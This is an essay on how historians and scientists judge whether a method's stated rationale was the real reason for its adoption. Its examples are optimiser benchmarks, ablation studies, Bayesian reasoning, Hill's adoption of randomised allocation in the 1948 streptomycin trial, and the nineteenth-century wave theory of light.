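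Some apparent successes come from a poor comparison. Developers of new optimisers have often claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that many of these comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied setup, changing the learning rate alone, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, made AdamW up to twice as fast. No new optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion adjustable numbers. A twofold speedup would therefore mostly reflect poor tuning of AdamW, and an inventor would be wrong to take it as confirmation of a theory.

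A false rationale can also lead to successes if it makes some of the same predictions as the true one. Someone who thought acid cured scurvy could have correctly predicted that oranges would work.

### Ablation

In an ablation, a researcher removes or replaces one part of a method and measures how much worse the method performs. A rationale that attributes the method's benefit to one part passes this test if the benefit disappears when the researcher removes that part and remains when they remove other parts instead. Ablation helps show why a method works, but it gives no information about why anyone adopted it.

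Removing part of a model can understate what that part does. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two small units accounted for slightly more than half of the judgement. Of 81 later units, 52 counteracted the signal from these core units and 16 reinforced it. When the researchers weakened the signal, the opposition also weakened, and in many cases eventually became support. The model's answer therefore changed less than the core units' importance would suggest. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposing units were there all along and respond roughly in proportion to how much of the signal is missing, whereas earlier researchers had described such changes as the network repairing itself. If so, two ways of removing the same part can give different results because they remove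 different amounts of its signal.

Ablation can also overstate what a part does. Tian cut the blocks that extend the receptive field out of a trained network, which also removed their normalisation layers. A network trained from scratch without those blocks learned to get its context another way. On simulated genomes, cutting the blocks reduced accuracy 8.3 times as much as training without them did, and on real human genetic data it reduced accuracy 16.1 times as much. The two losses were nearly equal when each normalisation layer used only one position at a time.

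*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that even a well-run ablation measures a part's contribution on only one benchmark, and that the part may not help on another. Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method.

### Selection among successful methods

People mostly examine the rationales of methods that succeeded, because they forget the failures. This makes a rationale look better than it is.

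Suppose researchers propose 200 methods, each with a plausible rationale, but only 20 of the rationales are true. Half the methods with a true rationale succeed. Of the other 180, 10 percent succeed through luck, careful tuning or a cause nobody has noticed.

| | Succeed | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rationale | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| False rationale | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| All methods | 28 | 172 | 200 |

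A textbook writer who describes the 28 successful methods will have a plausible rationale for each, but only 10 of those rationales (36 percent) are true. A true rationale made a method five times as likely to succeed, but most of the successful methods have false rationales because false rationales were nine times as common to begin with.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer, and it makes further evidence easy to add. In its odds form, for two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

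P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence, which equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more probable the evidence is if H₁ is true than if H₂ is. The odds of a true rationale start at 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio for success is 50 percent divided by 10 percent, or 5, so the odds become 5 to 9, a probability of about 36 percent.

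Now suppose someone runs an ablation on each of the 28 successful methods, and the benefit disappears in 90 percent of those with a true rationale and 20 percent of those with a false one. Losing the benefit is then 4.5 times likelier if the rationale is true. This raises the odds of a true rationale to 22.5 to 9, or a probability of 71 percent, which is still far from proof. Fairfield and Charman suggest reserving the word "decisive" for a likelihood ratio of roughly 1,000. Keeping the benefit would be more informative, because it is eight times likelier if the rationale is false and would lower the probability of a true one to about 6 percent.

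These results depend heavily on how often methods succeed for other reasons. If only 1 percent of methods with a false rationale succeeded, success alone would make a rationale about 85 percent likely to be true. The calculation also addresses only whether a rationale is true. Determining whether it was a working reason requires a separate calculation with different hypotheses, and an ablation would contribute nothing to it.

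The hypotheses need to be specific as well. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder suspect whose glove is found at the scene. The glove is strong evidence of guilt if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. "The rationale is false" also covers possibilities that predict different results. If a method works because of careful tuning, an ablation that removes the part credited in the rationale should do little harm. If that part helps for a reason not given in the rationale, removing it should do as much harm as if the rationale were true, so we can't use the ablation to distinguish between these two explanations.

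### Why the ratios cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying together the likelihood ratios for the eight kinds of evidence is correct only if each ratio takes the earlier evidence into account. Fairfield and Charman imagine a researcher who hears a story from an informant in December, then finds a similar story in a newspaper article from May. The informant can't have influenced the article, but he may have got his story from it. In that case, the researcher would be less surprised to find the article, and it may add little to what the informant said.

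The same thing can happen with ablations. Some methods with a false rationale pass because removing the part also damages something else, as with Tian's normalisation layers, and they will pass a repeat of the ablation for the same reason. Suppose a second laboratory repeats the ablation on the methods that passed the first. If all of them would pass again, the second result has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of a true rationale stays at 71 percent rather than rising to 92 percent, as it would if the odds were multiplied by 4.5 again.

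Different criteria can also share a source of error. An inventor who sincerely believes a rationale will probably state it early, write it in a notebook and build some feature of the method around it. Together these are good evidence of what the inventor believed, but they aren't three separate reasons to think that a hospital or company adopted the method for that reason. If the comparison method is badly tuned, an ablation and a new success may both seem to support the rationale. A visible record of success can keep a method in use after its rationale is refuted, and can also make us think that people would have adopted the method without the rationale. Allowing for all of this is often hard, and a rough judgement about which pieces of evidence could be wrong together may be more reliable than multiplying eight guesses together.

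### Several reasons acting together

So far a rationale has been treated as either a working reason or not, but people often have several reasons at once, and different people within an organisation may have different ones. For presidents who may have broken their election promises on economic policy both to serve voters and to enrich themselves, Fairfield and Charman suggest five rival hypotheses: predominantly to serve voters, both but mostly to serve voters, both about equally, both but mostly to enrich themselves, and predominantly to enrich themselves. A historian can then weigh the evidence for each, although the boundaries between them are hard to define.

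It is also unclear what it means to say that a method was adopted "mostly" for one reason. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, notes that classical physics can determine whether gravity or electricity contributes more to a particle's acceleration, because separate laws give the size of each force. No such laws exist for the reasons people adopt a method, and those reasons may work only in combination.

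Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that one event is never more of a cause of a particular outcome than another. When lightning starts a forest fire, the oxygen in the air was more necessary, because a careless smoker might have started the fire without the lightning but nothing could have burned without oxygen. The lightning came closer to being sufficient, because forests always contain oxygen and rarely burn. Philosophers have proposed several other measures, including closeness in time, and these can rank the same causes differently. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the opposite view, partly because so much ordinary thought relies on comparing causes.

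A historian of methods doesn't have to settle this dispute. Baron and colleagues accept that one factory can cause more pollution than another, and in the same way one rationale can cause more adoptions than another, or earlier ones. Suppose 100 hospitals adopt a technique that is cheap and saves lives. Sixty needed only the argument about cost, thirty needed only the argument about lives, and ten needed both. The argument about lives was then necessary at 40 hospitals and the argument about cost at 70. These add up to 110 because the ten hospitals are counted twice, and nothing about those ten determines how to divide the credit. But it is still useful to know that without the argument about lives, 60 hospitals would have adopted the technique instead of 100.

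## Private records: why medical trials adopted random allocation

In most medical trials today, researchers choose at random which patients get the new treatment. The statistician Ronald Fisher published a mathematical argument for random allocation in the 1920s and 1930s, mainly with crop experiments in mind. In 1948 the British Medical Research Council (MRC) reported a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin that made the method famous in medicine. The council probably wasn't applying Fisher's argument, although many historians assumed it was. The evidence comes from committee files, letters and successive editions of one textbook.

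### Alternation, random allocation and concealment

A fair trial compares groups of patients who are alike apart from their treatment. Until the 1940s, doctors who wanted such groups usually used *alternation*, in which the first patient gets the treatment, the second doesn't, the third does, and so on. In 1854 Thomas Graham Balfour tested whether belladonna prevents scarlet fever by dividing 151 boys into two groups. He took them alternately from a list "to avoid the imputation of selection".

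Under alternation, everyone knows which group the next patient will join. If the next patient will go untreated, a doctor may decide that a very sick man is unsuitable for the trial, or enter a healthier one first. The groups then differ before treatment begins, a problem called *allocation bias*.

In *random allocation*, researchers use a coin, shuffled cards or a table of random numbers to decide which patients get which treatment. Some were doing this long before 1948. *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (Yoshioka, 1998) describes a Detroit team that in 1931 tested sanocrysin, a gold compound then popular for tuberculosis. The team divided 24 patients into two closely matched groups and flipped a coin once to decide which group got the drug. The other group did better.

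A random order doesn't prevent allocation bias if the doctor can look up the next entry on the list. Researchers also need *concealment*, which means hiding each allocation from the people who admit patients until they have admitted them. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* points out that the planners of the streptomycin trial treated these as two steps, first drawing up a random list and then hiding it. *Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* examines a surgical trial in which concealment failed, although the list was properly random and kept in sealed envelopes. The organisers later moved the allocation to a central telephone service.

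Allocation can also be concealed without a random order. In 1943 and 1944 the MRC tested patulin, a possible remedy for the common cold. Philip D'Arcy Hart, who designed the trial, recalled that his team labelled two patulin groups and two placebo groups with letters and assigned people to the four in rotation. Knowing the next letter was little use without knowing which treatment it stood for.

### Fisher's argument

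In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), first published as a chapter of his book *The Design of Experiments* (1935), Fisher imagined a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four with milk first and four with tea first, and serves them in random order. She knows there are four of each and has to pick out the four that had milk first.

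She could choose four cups one after another in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways. Each set of four can be chosen in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so there are 1,680 / 24 = 70 possible sets. If she can't taste the difference, her chance of picking the right set is 1 in 70, or 1.4 percent. Getting three of the four right would be much less impressive, because a guesser would do at least that well 17 times in 70. With three cups of each kind, a guesser would get everything right 1 time in 20.

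The figure of 1 in 70 seems to require cups that are identical in every other way, which nobody can arrange. The tea changes strength between the first cup and the last, it cools, and the amounts of milk vary. Such differences can greatly change the woman's odds. Fisher noted that if only the milk-first cups had sugar, she would probably group those cups together, which would give her an even chance of being completely right.

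Random order removes the problem without making the cups any more alike. Suppose that she can't taste which liquid went in first, but that strength, temperature or anything else inclines her towards some sets of cups more than others. Let q(S) be the probability that she picks a particular set S. If the experimenter chose the milk-first cups at random, every set has a 1 in 70 chance of being the right one, whatever her inclinations. Her chance of being completely right is therefore

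P(all correct) = Σ q(S) × 1/70 = 1/70

where the sum covers all 70 sets, and the answer follows because the values of q(S) add up to 1. The experimenter doesn't need to know how the cups differ, or by how much.

Alternation gives no such guarantee. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the first cup gets milk or tea first, and then alternates. Each pot of tea fills two cups, and the second is always stronger. A woman who can't taste the order of pouring but sorts the cups by strength will divide them exactly as the experimenter did, and she has a 1 in 2 chance of naming the two kinds correctly.

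In a medical trial, patients take the place of cups. If a drug has no effect, each patient would have done equally well in either group, so researchers can calculate how often the allocation alone would produce a difference as large as the one they see. Senn (2026), in *Randomisation in Clinical Trials*, gives the example of ten patients, who can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. The most extreme result, counting both directions, has a probability of 2/252, or about 0.8 percent. Researchers who use alternation can do the same arithmetic, but they have to assume that patients arrive in an order unconnected with their chances of recovery. That assumption may well be roughly true, but random allocation makes it unnecessary.

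Fisher's guarantee covers differences that exist before the allocation and chance events after it. If nurses look after the treated patients more carefully, a random list does not correct for the difference in care.

### Hill's papers from 1933 to 1955

Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, designed the allocation scheme for the streptomycin trial. In December 1933 he had written a memorandum on an MRC trial of a serum for lobar pneumonia. The doctors in that trial were told to give the serum to every other patient, but there was evidence that some had put older patients in the untreated group to avoid wasting serum on them. Hill's criticism was so damning that the council's secretary wouldn't show it even to those doctors.

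Iain Chalmers suggests in *Why transition from alternation to randomisation in clinical trials was made* (1999) that this episode started Hill's interest in concealment. The memorandum has disappeared, but people who saw it recorded Hill's advice to make sure "that the division of cases really did ensure a random selection". Chalmers takes this to mean that doctors should not know allocations in advance. But there is nothing about concealment or random numbers in the surviving words, and Hill may have meant only that the doctors should have alternated strictly.

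Hill's later use of "random" makes that a real possibility. In *Principles of Medical Statistics* (1937), which became the standard textbook for doctors, he gave as an example of random allocation "cases being alternately placed in the treated and untreated groups". He claimed that this method let in no conscious or unconscious bias, and illustrated it with the pneumonia trial he had criticised four years earlier. On the page before he recommended alternation, he cited *The Design of Experiments*, in which Fisher had warned against systematic arrangements of this sort. Hill therefore had access to Fisher's argument in 1937 but didn't use it.

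The private records of the streptomycin trial itself contain little about random allocation. Yoshioka found that the word "random" appears nowhere in the council's streptomycin files for 1946, and that only one letter from that year explicitly mentions the scheme. The minutes of the trial committee's first meeting, on 21 November 1946, record that members fully discussed the use of controls, but not how they would choose them. This omission doesn't favour either explanation much, because minutes that leave out the method of allocation would naturally leave out the reason for it too.

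The report published in 1948 is more informative. Hill used random numbers to draw up a separate list for each sex at each hospital. The allocations were kept in numbered, sealed envelopes, and none of the investigators knew what was in them. The central office opened the next envelope only after a panel had accepted a patient. Fisher had never needed this arrangement for his crop experiments, because plots of land don't arrive one at a time and nobody can reject one after seeing the list. The envelopes are good evidence that Hill was worried about doctors' choices, although he could also have accepted Fisher's argument.

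The doctors also faced outside pressure. Tuberculosis killed about 25,000 people a year in Britain, but the government had bought only 50 kilograms of streptomycin. The BBC broadcast emergency appeals for the drug, and a black market developed. According to Yoshioka, random allocation spared the doctors from deciding who would get it. When one physician tried to enrol a patient, D'Arcy Hart's secretary could reply that "we don't decide" whether a case is a treated one. Yoshioka tentatively concludes that Hill devised the scheme to make the groups comparable, and that the demand for fair shares made it possible to carry out. *Clinical trials and the reorganization of medical research* similarly connects the rise of randomised trials in Britain with the growth of central planning in health and research.

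Hill recommended alternation in his textbook until the sixth edition, in 1955. In that edition he listed three great advantages of random allocation: it keeps doctors' preferences out of the allocation, it prevents them from overcorrecting for a bias they suspect in themselves, and it protects them from the accusation that they rigged the groups. He wrote this list long after the trial, so it could be a later rationale. But it agrees with the design of the envelopes and omits Fisher's argument, which Hill would surely have mentioned here if he had relied on it.

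### What the participants remembered

The older account of the trial gave statistical theory the main role. Harry Marks, a historian of medicine, wrote in 1997 that the randomised trial extended Fisher's ideas about experimental design. In 2001, Jean-Paul Gaudillière described a direct line from the statistician Karl Pearson to Hill, through Fisher and Hill's superior, Major Greenwood ("Major" was his first name). Chalmers replied that doctors had used alternation to make comparisons fair long before Fisher wrote anything. In his view, Hill switched to random numbers because they made the next allocation harder to guess.

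Several of the people involved, including Hill himself, said that his motive was concealment. Chalmers reports that Hill told him this in 1982, and that Guy Scadding, a chest physician on the trial committee, told him the same in 1999. D'Arcy Hart, who worked on both the patulin and streptomycin trials and compared them in *A change in scientific approach* (1999), also gave this motive. Scadding did not remember anyone bringing up statistical theory. Hill wrote to Chalmers in 1988 that he might have been influenced by Fisher, "but not very much", and that he thought Fisher was wrong about the tea experiment.

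Hill's objection was apparently that Fisher should not have told the woman there would be four cups of each kind. Senn answers that she might guess this anyway, in which case her chance of success is still 1 in 70. If she doesn't guess it, her chance is lower, and the experimenter can't know which figure to use without telling her. The objection matters more to the historian as evidence that Hill had engaged with the central example of Fisher's theory.

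These recollections have weaknesses. Hill was in his eighties or nineties when he gave them. The witnesses are not independent, since Scadding had attended Hill's lectures in the 1930s and may have learned the reason for the scheme from him. Even a sincere witness can be mistaken about his own reasons. Hill may also have had a motive to play down any debt to Fisher, who had become a paid consultant to the tobacco industry and disputed the research by Hill and Richard Doll that linked smoking to lung cancer. That motive could not have affected the 1937 textbook or the 1948 report, because both came out before the smoking research.

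Hill's 1990 memoir is harder to accept. He wrote that he had deliberately left the words "randomization" and "random sampling numbers" out of his early teaching, because he was trying to persuade doctors to run controlled trials at all and "might have scared them off". If that is true, the 1937 textbook is poor evidence of what he thought at the time. But Yoshioka finds no sign in Hill's early articles that he doubted alternation, and Hill did include standard errors and correlation in the textbook, which might also have scared doctors off. A memoir written half a century later can't establish what he was thinking in 1937. Hill also doesn't say in it that the reason for randomizing he had kept to himself was Fisher's.

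At a meeting in 1982, Hill credited Pearson and Greenwood instead, saying that "we got these ideas in our heads all along before Fisher". His claim has some support. *Major Greenwood (1880–1949)* quotes a history of clinical trials according to which Greenwood and the statistician Udny Yule had discussed random allocation for typhoid and cholera vaccines before Fisher, although none of the vaccine studies they described had used it. So the older historians may have been partly right about where Hill got the idea of random allocation, but wrong about the role of Fisher's theory.

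The best support for Chalmers comes from comparing trials. The two rationales lead to different methods when researchers can disguise the treatment. By Fisher's argument, a random order is better in every trial, but someone who cares only about concealment can use rotation as long as nobody can tell the drug from the placebo. The patulin trial had disguised treatments and used rotation. When Scadding tested dysentery drugs during the war, he used suspensions that looked the same, and he used alternation. Researchers couldn't disguise the treatment in the streptomycin trial, and Scadding gave this as the reason it used the more complicated method of random numbers and sealed envelopes.

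The comparison is imperfect, because Greenwood and a colleague were the statisticians for the patulin trial, and Hill might have designed it differently. The MRC also went back to alternation in some later streptomycin trials, which neither rationale explains well. And Fisher could have influenced the streptomycin trial through somebody else. In 1944 the American tuberculosis researchers William Feldman and Corwin Hinshaw had recommended "some procedure of chance" for allocating patients, and Feldman lectured in Britain in July 1946, just before the MRC began planning the trial. Still, Hill never mentions Fisher's theory in the surviving documents where he gives his reasons, and in most of them he mentions concealment or fairness.

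### Whether Hill understood the theory

In a history published in 2026, Robert Matthews, a mathematician at Aston University, accepts Chalmers's account of the motive but thinks that historians have been too kind to Hill. He argues that Hill never properly grasped what random allocation does, whereas the usual view is that Hill understood Fisher but had more practical concerns.

Matthews's main evidence is a mistake that Hill kept making. Alternation produces random groups only if patients already arrive in random order, and nothing about illness, referral or admission ensures that they do. Matthews calls assuming a random order of arrival the "quasirandomness fallacy". The fallacy appears in Hill's 1937 textbook, and he still believed something like it in 1990, when he wrote that strict alternation would probably be random, though he thought strictness "a very large IF". Hill also admitted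 to being weak at mathematics. He found Pearson's lectures too advanced for him, and he once wrote to Fisher that he could never follow Fisher's mathematics.

Matthews also points out that Fisher's theory has practical benefits, such as dealing with unknown causes of bias and with small numbers of patients. These would have helped Hill persuade doctors, so the fact that he never mentioned them is some evidence that he didn't see them. But Hill believed that doctors would have told him to go to hell if he had started with anything abstruse, so he might have left out a theory he understood perfectly well. In 1982 he wrote that he had "deliberately turned my back on Fisher's methods", referring to Fisher's elaborate designs and analyses, but he could have done that whether or not he understood the theory.

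Donald Mainland wrote for the same readers as Hill but, unlike Hill, accepted Fisher's reason for randomising. He was a professor of anatomy in Canada who had run into statistical trouble in his work on embryos. In 1928 a colleague showed him Fisher's first textbook, and he later spent several summers with Fisher in London. In his *Elementary Medical Statistics* (1952), he told doctors to allocate treatments strictly at random, three years before Hill's textbook did. Like Fisher, he argued that the groups will never be equal, so researchers should allocate patients in a way that lets them calculate how much to allow for the inequality. He warned that alternation could coincide with an unnoticed weekly pattern in the patients a clinic receives. He said that leaving out randomisation because one can't see a source of bias was like trusting that laboratory glassware is clean because it doesn't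 look dirty.

Vern Farewell, a biostatistician at Cambridge who studied the 1952 book in detail, also finds much more of Fisher's influence in Mainland's work than in Hill's. He notes that Mainland wrote more about hidden bias in the estimated effect of a treatment, while Fisher had written more about estimating the size of the error. Farewell suggests that Mainland's laboratory background may have helped, since randomising is easier in a laboratory than on a ward, where doctors want a say in how their patients are treated.

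Fisher's argument could therefore persuade a medical researcher, as it did Mainland, but as far as the records show, it was not why the streptomycin trial used random allocation. The argument was correct, it had been in print for more than ten years, and Hill knew of it. It also applied to his trial, because a concealed random list has the properties Fisher proved whatever the reason for using it. Someone who knew only the dates and the mathematics would naturally have concluded that Fisher's theory led the trial to use random allocation.

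The answer may be different for people who took up random allocation later, and Hill's papers can't show what persuaded them. In a survey of trials in pregnancy and newborn care from 57 countries, alternation and similar methods remained the main approach until the early 1960s and still accounted for nearly a quarter of trials in the late 1970s. Many researchers therefore adopted random allocation after statisticians trained in Fisher's methods had moved into medicine. One of these statisticians, William Cochran, helped introduce some randomisation into the American polio vaccine trial in the 1950s.

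### What randomisation is for

Statisticians and philosophers still disagree about which rationale for random allocation is right. David Cox, one of the leading statisticians of his generation, recalls in *Randomization for concealment* that his 1958 book on planning experiments had a section on randomisation as a device for concealment. Chalmers cites him as holding that concealment is the primary reason to randomise in trials. Chalmers and a colleague have even written that random allocation has no statistical advantage over strict alternation. Taken literally, that claim is wrong, as the strong and weak cups of tea show, but the advantage may be small in practice. Peter Armitage, a statistician who worked with Hill, agreed that alternation can go wrong if one patient's result is related to the next one's, but doubted that the effect would be important.

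Many textbooks give a different reason, that randomisation makes the groups equal in everything except the treatment. Worrall attacked this claim in 2002. He argued that indefinitely many factors might affect recovery, so for all anyone knows it is quite likely that the groups differ in at least one of them. If there were 100 independent factors, each with a 5 percent chance of being badly unbalanced, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 percent.

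Senn, in *Randomisation is not about balance, nor about homogeneity but about randomness*, agrees that randomisation doesn't produce balance, but denies that it needs to. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many factors besides the treatment can make one group do better than the other.
2. Only their combined effect matters.
3. The same factors also make patients within each group differ from one another.
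4. If the allocation is random, these factors have no tendency to produce more variation between the groups than within them.
5. Researchers can therefore use the variation within the groups to estimate how far the result might be off.

The second step considerably weakens Worrall's point about the large number of factors, because their effects partly cancel out. If each of 100 independent factors typically shifts the result by one unit in a random direction, together they typically shift it by about 10 units (the square root of 100), not 100.

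Senn illustrates the rest with an asthma trial that compared two inhaled treatments in two ways. In one comparison, 71 patients took both treatments on different occasions, so each patient's genes and life history were the same for both. In the other, 37 patients took one treatment and a different 37 took the other, with nothing to balance these factors. The two estimates of the difference in lung function were 0.2 litres apart, which is not negligible. But the second estimate's variance was more than 30 times as large, so its margin of error was much wider and included the first estimate. Senn concludes that the second comparison was less precise but no less valid. If researchers knew that every factor was balanced, the usual analysis would be wrong, because it would allow for errors that could not have occurred.

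This is a good answer to the claim that hidden imbalances make the analysis invalid, but it leaves the worry that the groups in a particular trial may happen to be very unequal, however well the method performs on average. Senn accepts part of this worry and uses two dice to explain which part. Before anyone rolls them, the chance of a total of ten is 1 in 12. If we then see that the first die shows a two, the chance is zero, and if it shows a five, the chance is 1 in 6. But if someone rolls the first die and hides it, 1 in 12 is still the right answer. In the same way, researchers who can see that one group is older should adjust for age, even though they randomised. For factors that nobody has measured, they can rely on the probabilities that random allocation provides.

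In most trials patients arrive one at a time, so researchers can't inspect a random allocation and draw another if the groups look unequal, though some critics, including Worrall, have written as if they could. The allocation list may assign a treatment to the 89th patient long before anyone knows who that will be.

Senn lists three purposes for randomisation: to allow properly for factors nobody has observed, to promote confidence in the results, and to help keep patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Hill's 1955 list has a good deal in common with the second and third but lacks the first.

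## Published arguments and calculations: light waves and quantum mechanics

Historians rarely have as many private records as they do for the streptomycin trial. More often they rely on what scientists published, which includes both general arguments about method and detailed calculations. They have mostly studied the arguments in the nineteenth-century debate about whether light is a wave. For quantum mechanics they have also traced the calculations, which suggest that the theory did not originate in the philosophical rule Werner Heisenberg put at the start of his 1925 paper.

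### Induction and hypothesis

In 1802 the physician Thomas Young revived the theory that light is a wave. Newton's followers held that light is a stream of particles, and one of them, Henry Brougham, attacked Young in the *Edinburgh Review*. Achinstein's *Waves and Scientific Method* quotes Brougham's complaint that a hypothesis is "a work of fancy, useless in science". Brougham thought Young should have drawn his conclusions from observations instead of making up a hypothesis to explain them.

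This view is called *inductivism*. John Stuart Mill later worked out a sophisticated version with three steps. A scientist first generalises from observed cases to causes and the laws they follow, then calculates what those laws imply, and finally compares the results with observation. The *method of hypothesis* leaves out the first step, so scientists may propose any hypothesis and judge it by its consequences.

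William Whewell, the leading advocate of the method, set four conditions for accepting a hypothesis. It should explain the facts that prompted it, predict new ones, and account for facts of a different kind from those it was designed for. The theory it belongs to should also become simpler and more coherent over time. Whewell considered a hypothesis that met all four conditions virtually certain. Mill, who unlike Whewell did not accept the wave theory, replied that two conflicting hypotheses can fit the same facts, and that successful predictions mostly impress "the uninformed".

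Many inductivists also accepted the *vera causa* ("true cause") rule. By the early nineteenth century, it generally meant that scientists should not give unseen things any property that observable bodies lack. Particles of light passed this test because they were supposed to obey Newton's laws like any other body. Light waves needed something to travel in, which every wave theorist of the time supposed was the ether, an elastic fluid filling all of space. The ether was supposed to be weightless, a property nobody had ever observed in a body.

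### Whether the wave theory changed the standards

In *Waves, Particles, Independent Tests and the Limits of Inductivism*, Laudan (1993) defends his 1981 claim that wave theorists took up the method of hypothesis because they needed it. As long as scientists enforced the vera causa rule, the ether was unacceptable however much it explained. The method of hypothesis let wave theorists argue from the theory's results, which then helped promote the method. The historian Geoffrey Cantor came to a similar conclusion after noticing how heavily Brougham and other particle theorists relied on inductivist language.

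Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied that there should be a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a disk, and there is. In 1833 William Rowan Hamilton used Fresnel's theory to predict that certain crystals would spread a ray of light into a cone, which nobody had seen, and Humphrey Lloyd confirmed the prediction within a year. Most physicists had accepted the wave theory by the late 1830s.

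If Laudan is right, scientists adopted the method of hypothesis because it let them keep a theory they wanted, not because philosophers had discovered a flaw in induction. That doesn't make the method a bad one. On Laudan's normative naturalism, a good record justifies a method whatever first attracted people to it. The record here is mixed, because the predictions were correct but physicists gave up the ether after Einstein's work on relativity in 1905. The case therefore supports using the method to find theories that predict well more than using it to find out what unseen things exist.

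Brougham's attacks are weak evidence that the vera causa rule held anyone back, because he opposed the wave theory anyway and may have used any argument available. Baden Powell's case is better evidence. He was sympathetic to the wave theory and used its principle of interference in his own work, but he would not accept the ether because nobody had established its existence independently. He had no obvious motive to invent this objection. The astronomer George Airy also held back, but his reason was that too little was known about the ether's composition to choose between models of it, which could have been ordinary caution.

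The argument for the method appeared early enough to have been one of the reasons physicists adopted it. John Herschel wrote in 1827, while physicists were still debating the wave theory, that nothing stronger could be said for a hypothesis than that it lets us predict facts "opposed to received notions". Laudan cites Whewell's analysis of the case from 1840, but by then most physicists had already switched to the wave theory.

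### Achinstein's elimination argument

Achinstein denies that the wave and particle theorists disagreed much about method. In his view, the wave theorists also reasoned inductively and supported their theory largely by ruling out the particle theory.

His main example is diffraction, the pattern of bands that light forms at the edges of a small object's shadow. Particle theorists explained the bands by supposing that the object exerts forces on passing particles, pulling some into the shadow and pushing others away. Fresnel reported that the pattern did not vary with the object's mass or shape. Known forces depend on both, so he concluded that the supposed forces were very improbable.

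Achinstein restates the argument using probabilities. Let W be the wave theory, P the particle theory and A the assumption about forces. O stands for certain observations of light, b for background knowledge, and p(X | Y) for the probability of X given Y.

1. Light almost certainly consists of either waves or particles: p(W or P | O & b) ≈ 1.
2. The forces are much more probable given the particle theory than they are without it: p(A | P & O & b) ≫ p(A | O & b).
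3. The particle theory is therefore very improbable: p(P | O & b) ≈ 0.
4. The wave theory is therefore very probable: p(W | O & b) ≈ 1.
5. The wave theory also implies the other known facts O₁ to Oₙ, so it remains very probable when we take them into account: p(W | O₁, …, Oₙ & O & b) ≈ 1.

The third step follows because P and A cannot be more probable together than A is alone. This means that

p(P | O & b) ≤ p(A | O & b) / p(A | P & O & b)

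Suppose the forces have a probability of 90 percent given the particle theory, but only 1 percent on the evidence as a whole. The particle theory then has a probability of at most 1/90, or about 1.1 percent. If it is 99 percent certain that light consists of either particles or waves, the wave theory has a probability of at least about 97.9 percent.

Some evidence suggests that wave theorists argued like this. Young, Fresnel, Herschel and Lloyd began major presentations of the theory by assuming that light is either waves or particles. Lloyd justified the assumption by arguing that when anything travels from one place to another at a finite speed, either a body moves or a medium vibrates. But Achinstein acknowledges that he has gone beyond what they wrote. They did not state their case in terms of probability, and they never compared how probable the forces were with and without the particle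 theory.

Laudan objects that ruling out particles would not have shown which wave theory to believe. The vibrations ran across the direction of travel in Fresnel's theory but not in Young's, and theorists also disagreed about how the ether interacts with matter. All these theories shared the ether. The first step therefore amounts to assuming that light is either a stream of particles or a disturbance in a weightless elastic fluid, and it's much less obvious that these are the only possibilities.

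The ether also seems to fail Achinstein's own test. It was very probable given the wave theory but improbable without it, since nobody knew of any weightless bodies. The inequality that makes the particle theory improbable would then make the wave theory improbable too, and they can't both be improbable if one of them is almost certainly true. Achinstein could reply that once particles are ruled out, something must be vibrating, so the ether is not improbable given all the evidence. But a particle theorist who thought waves had been ruled out could defend the forces in the same way.

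Achinstein and Laudan also disagree about how much predictions support a theory. Achinstein holds that a theory cannot become highly probable just by explaining and predicting facts, however many there are. Laudan asks why, in that case, wave theorists made so much of their predictions, and finds no sign that they shared Achinstein's view. Bayes' rule helps to show what is right in each position. Suppose a theory starts with a probability of 1 percent and implies a result that would have a 10 percent chance if the theory were false. If the result occurs, the odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9 percent. Three such results would raise it to about 91 percent, provided that each would still have a 10 percent chance if the theory were false and the earlier results had occurred. Mill's point about conflicting hypotheses is a reason to doubt this condition, because if another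 theory implies the same results, they make that theory more probable too.

Laudan has the stronger argument about what wave theorists valued in public. Cantor found that by the 1830s their most repeated claim was that the wave theory explained more than the particle theory. In 1833 Powell tabulated 23 optical phenomena and rated the wave theory's explanation "perfect" for 18 and the particle theory's for 5. He found no wave explanation for 2 of them and no particle explanation for 12. But Achinstein is right that the case was comparative, since Powell rated both theories.

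Thagard and Eliasmith (1997) also analyse this debate, but by how well each theory's explanations cohere. When several accounts of the logic fit the same publications reasonably well, the fit is weak evidence that anyone reasoned as any particular one describes.

### Whether the arguments changed anyone's mind

Laudan and Achinstein both rely mainly on how scientists defended their theories in print. Lugg (1984), in *Changing Fortunes of the Method of Hypothesis*, questions whether such statements describe what scientists did. The paper reviews the book in which Laudan extended his claim well beyond optics, to the rise and fall of the method of hypothesis over three centuries. Lugg suggests that professions of faith in induction or hypothesis may have been part of the ideology of science, and may have exaggerated the caution and boldness that scientists always need.

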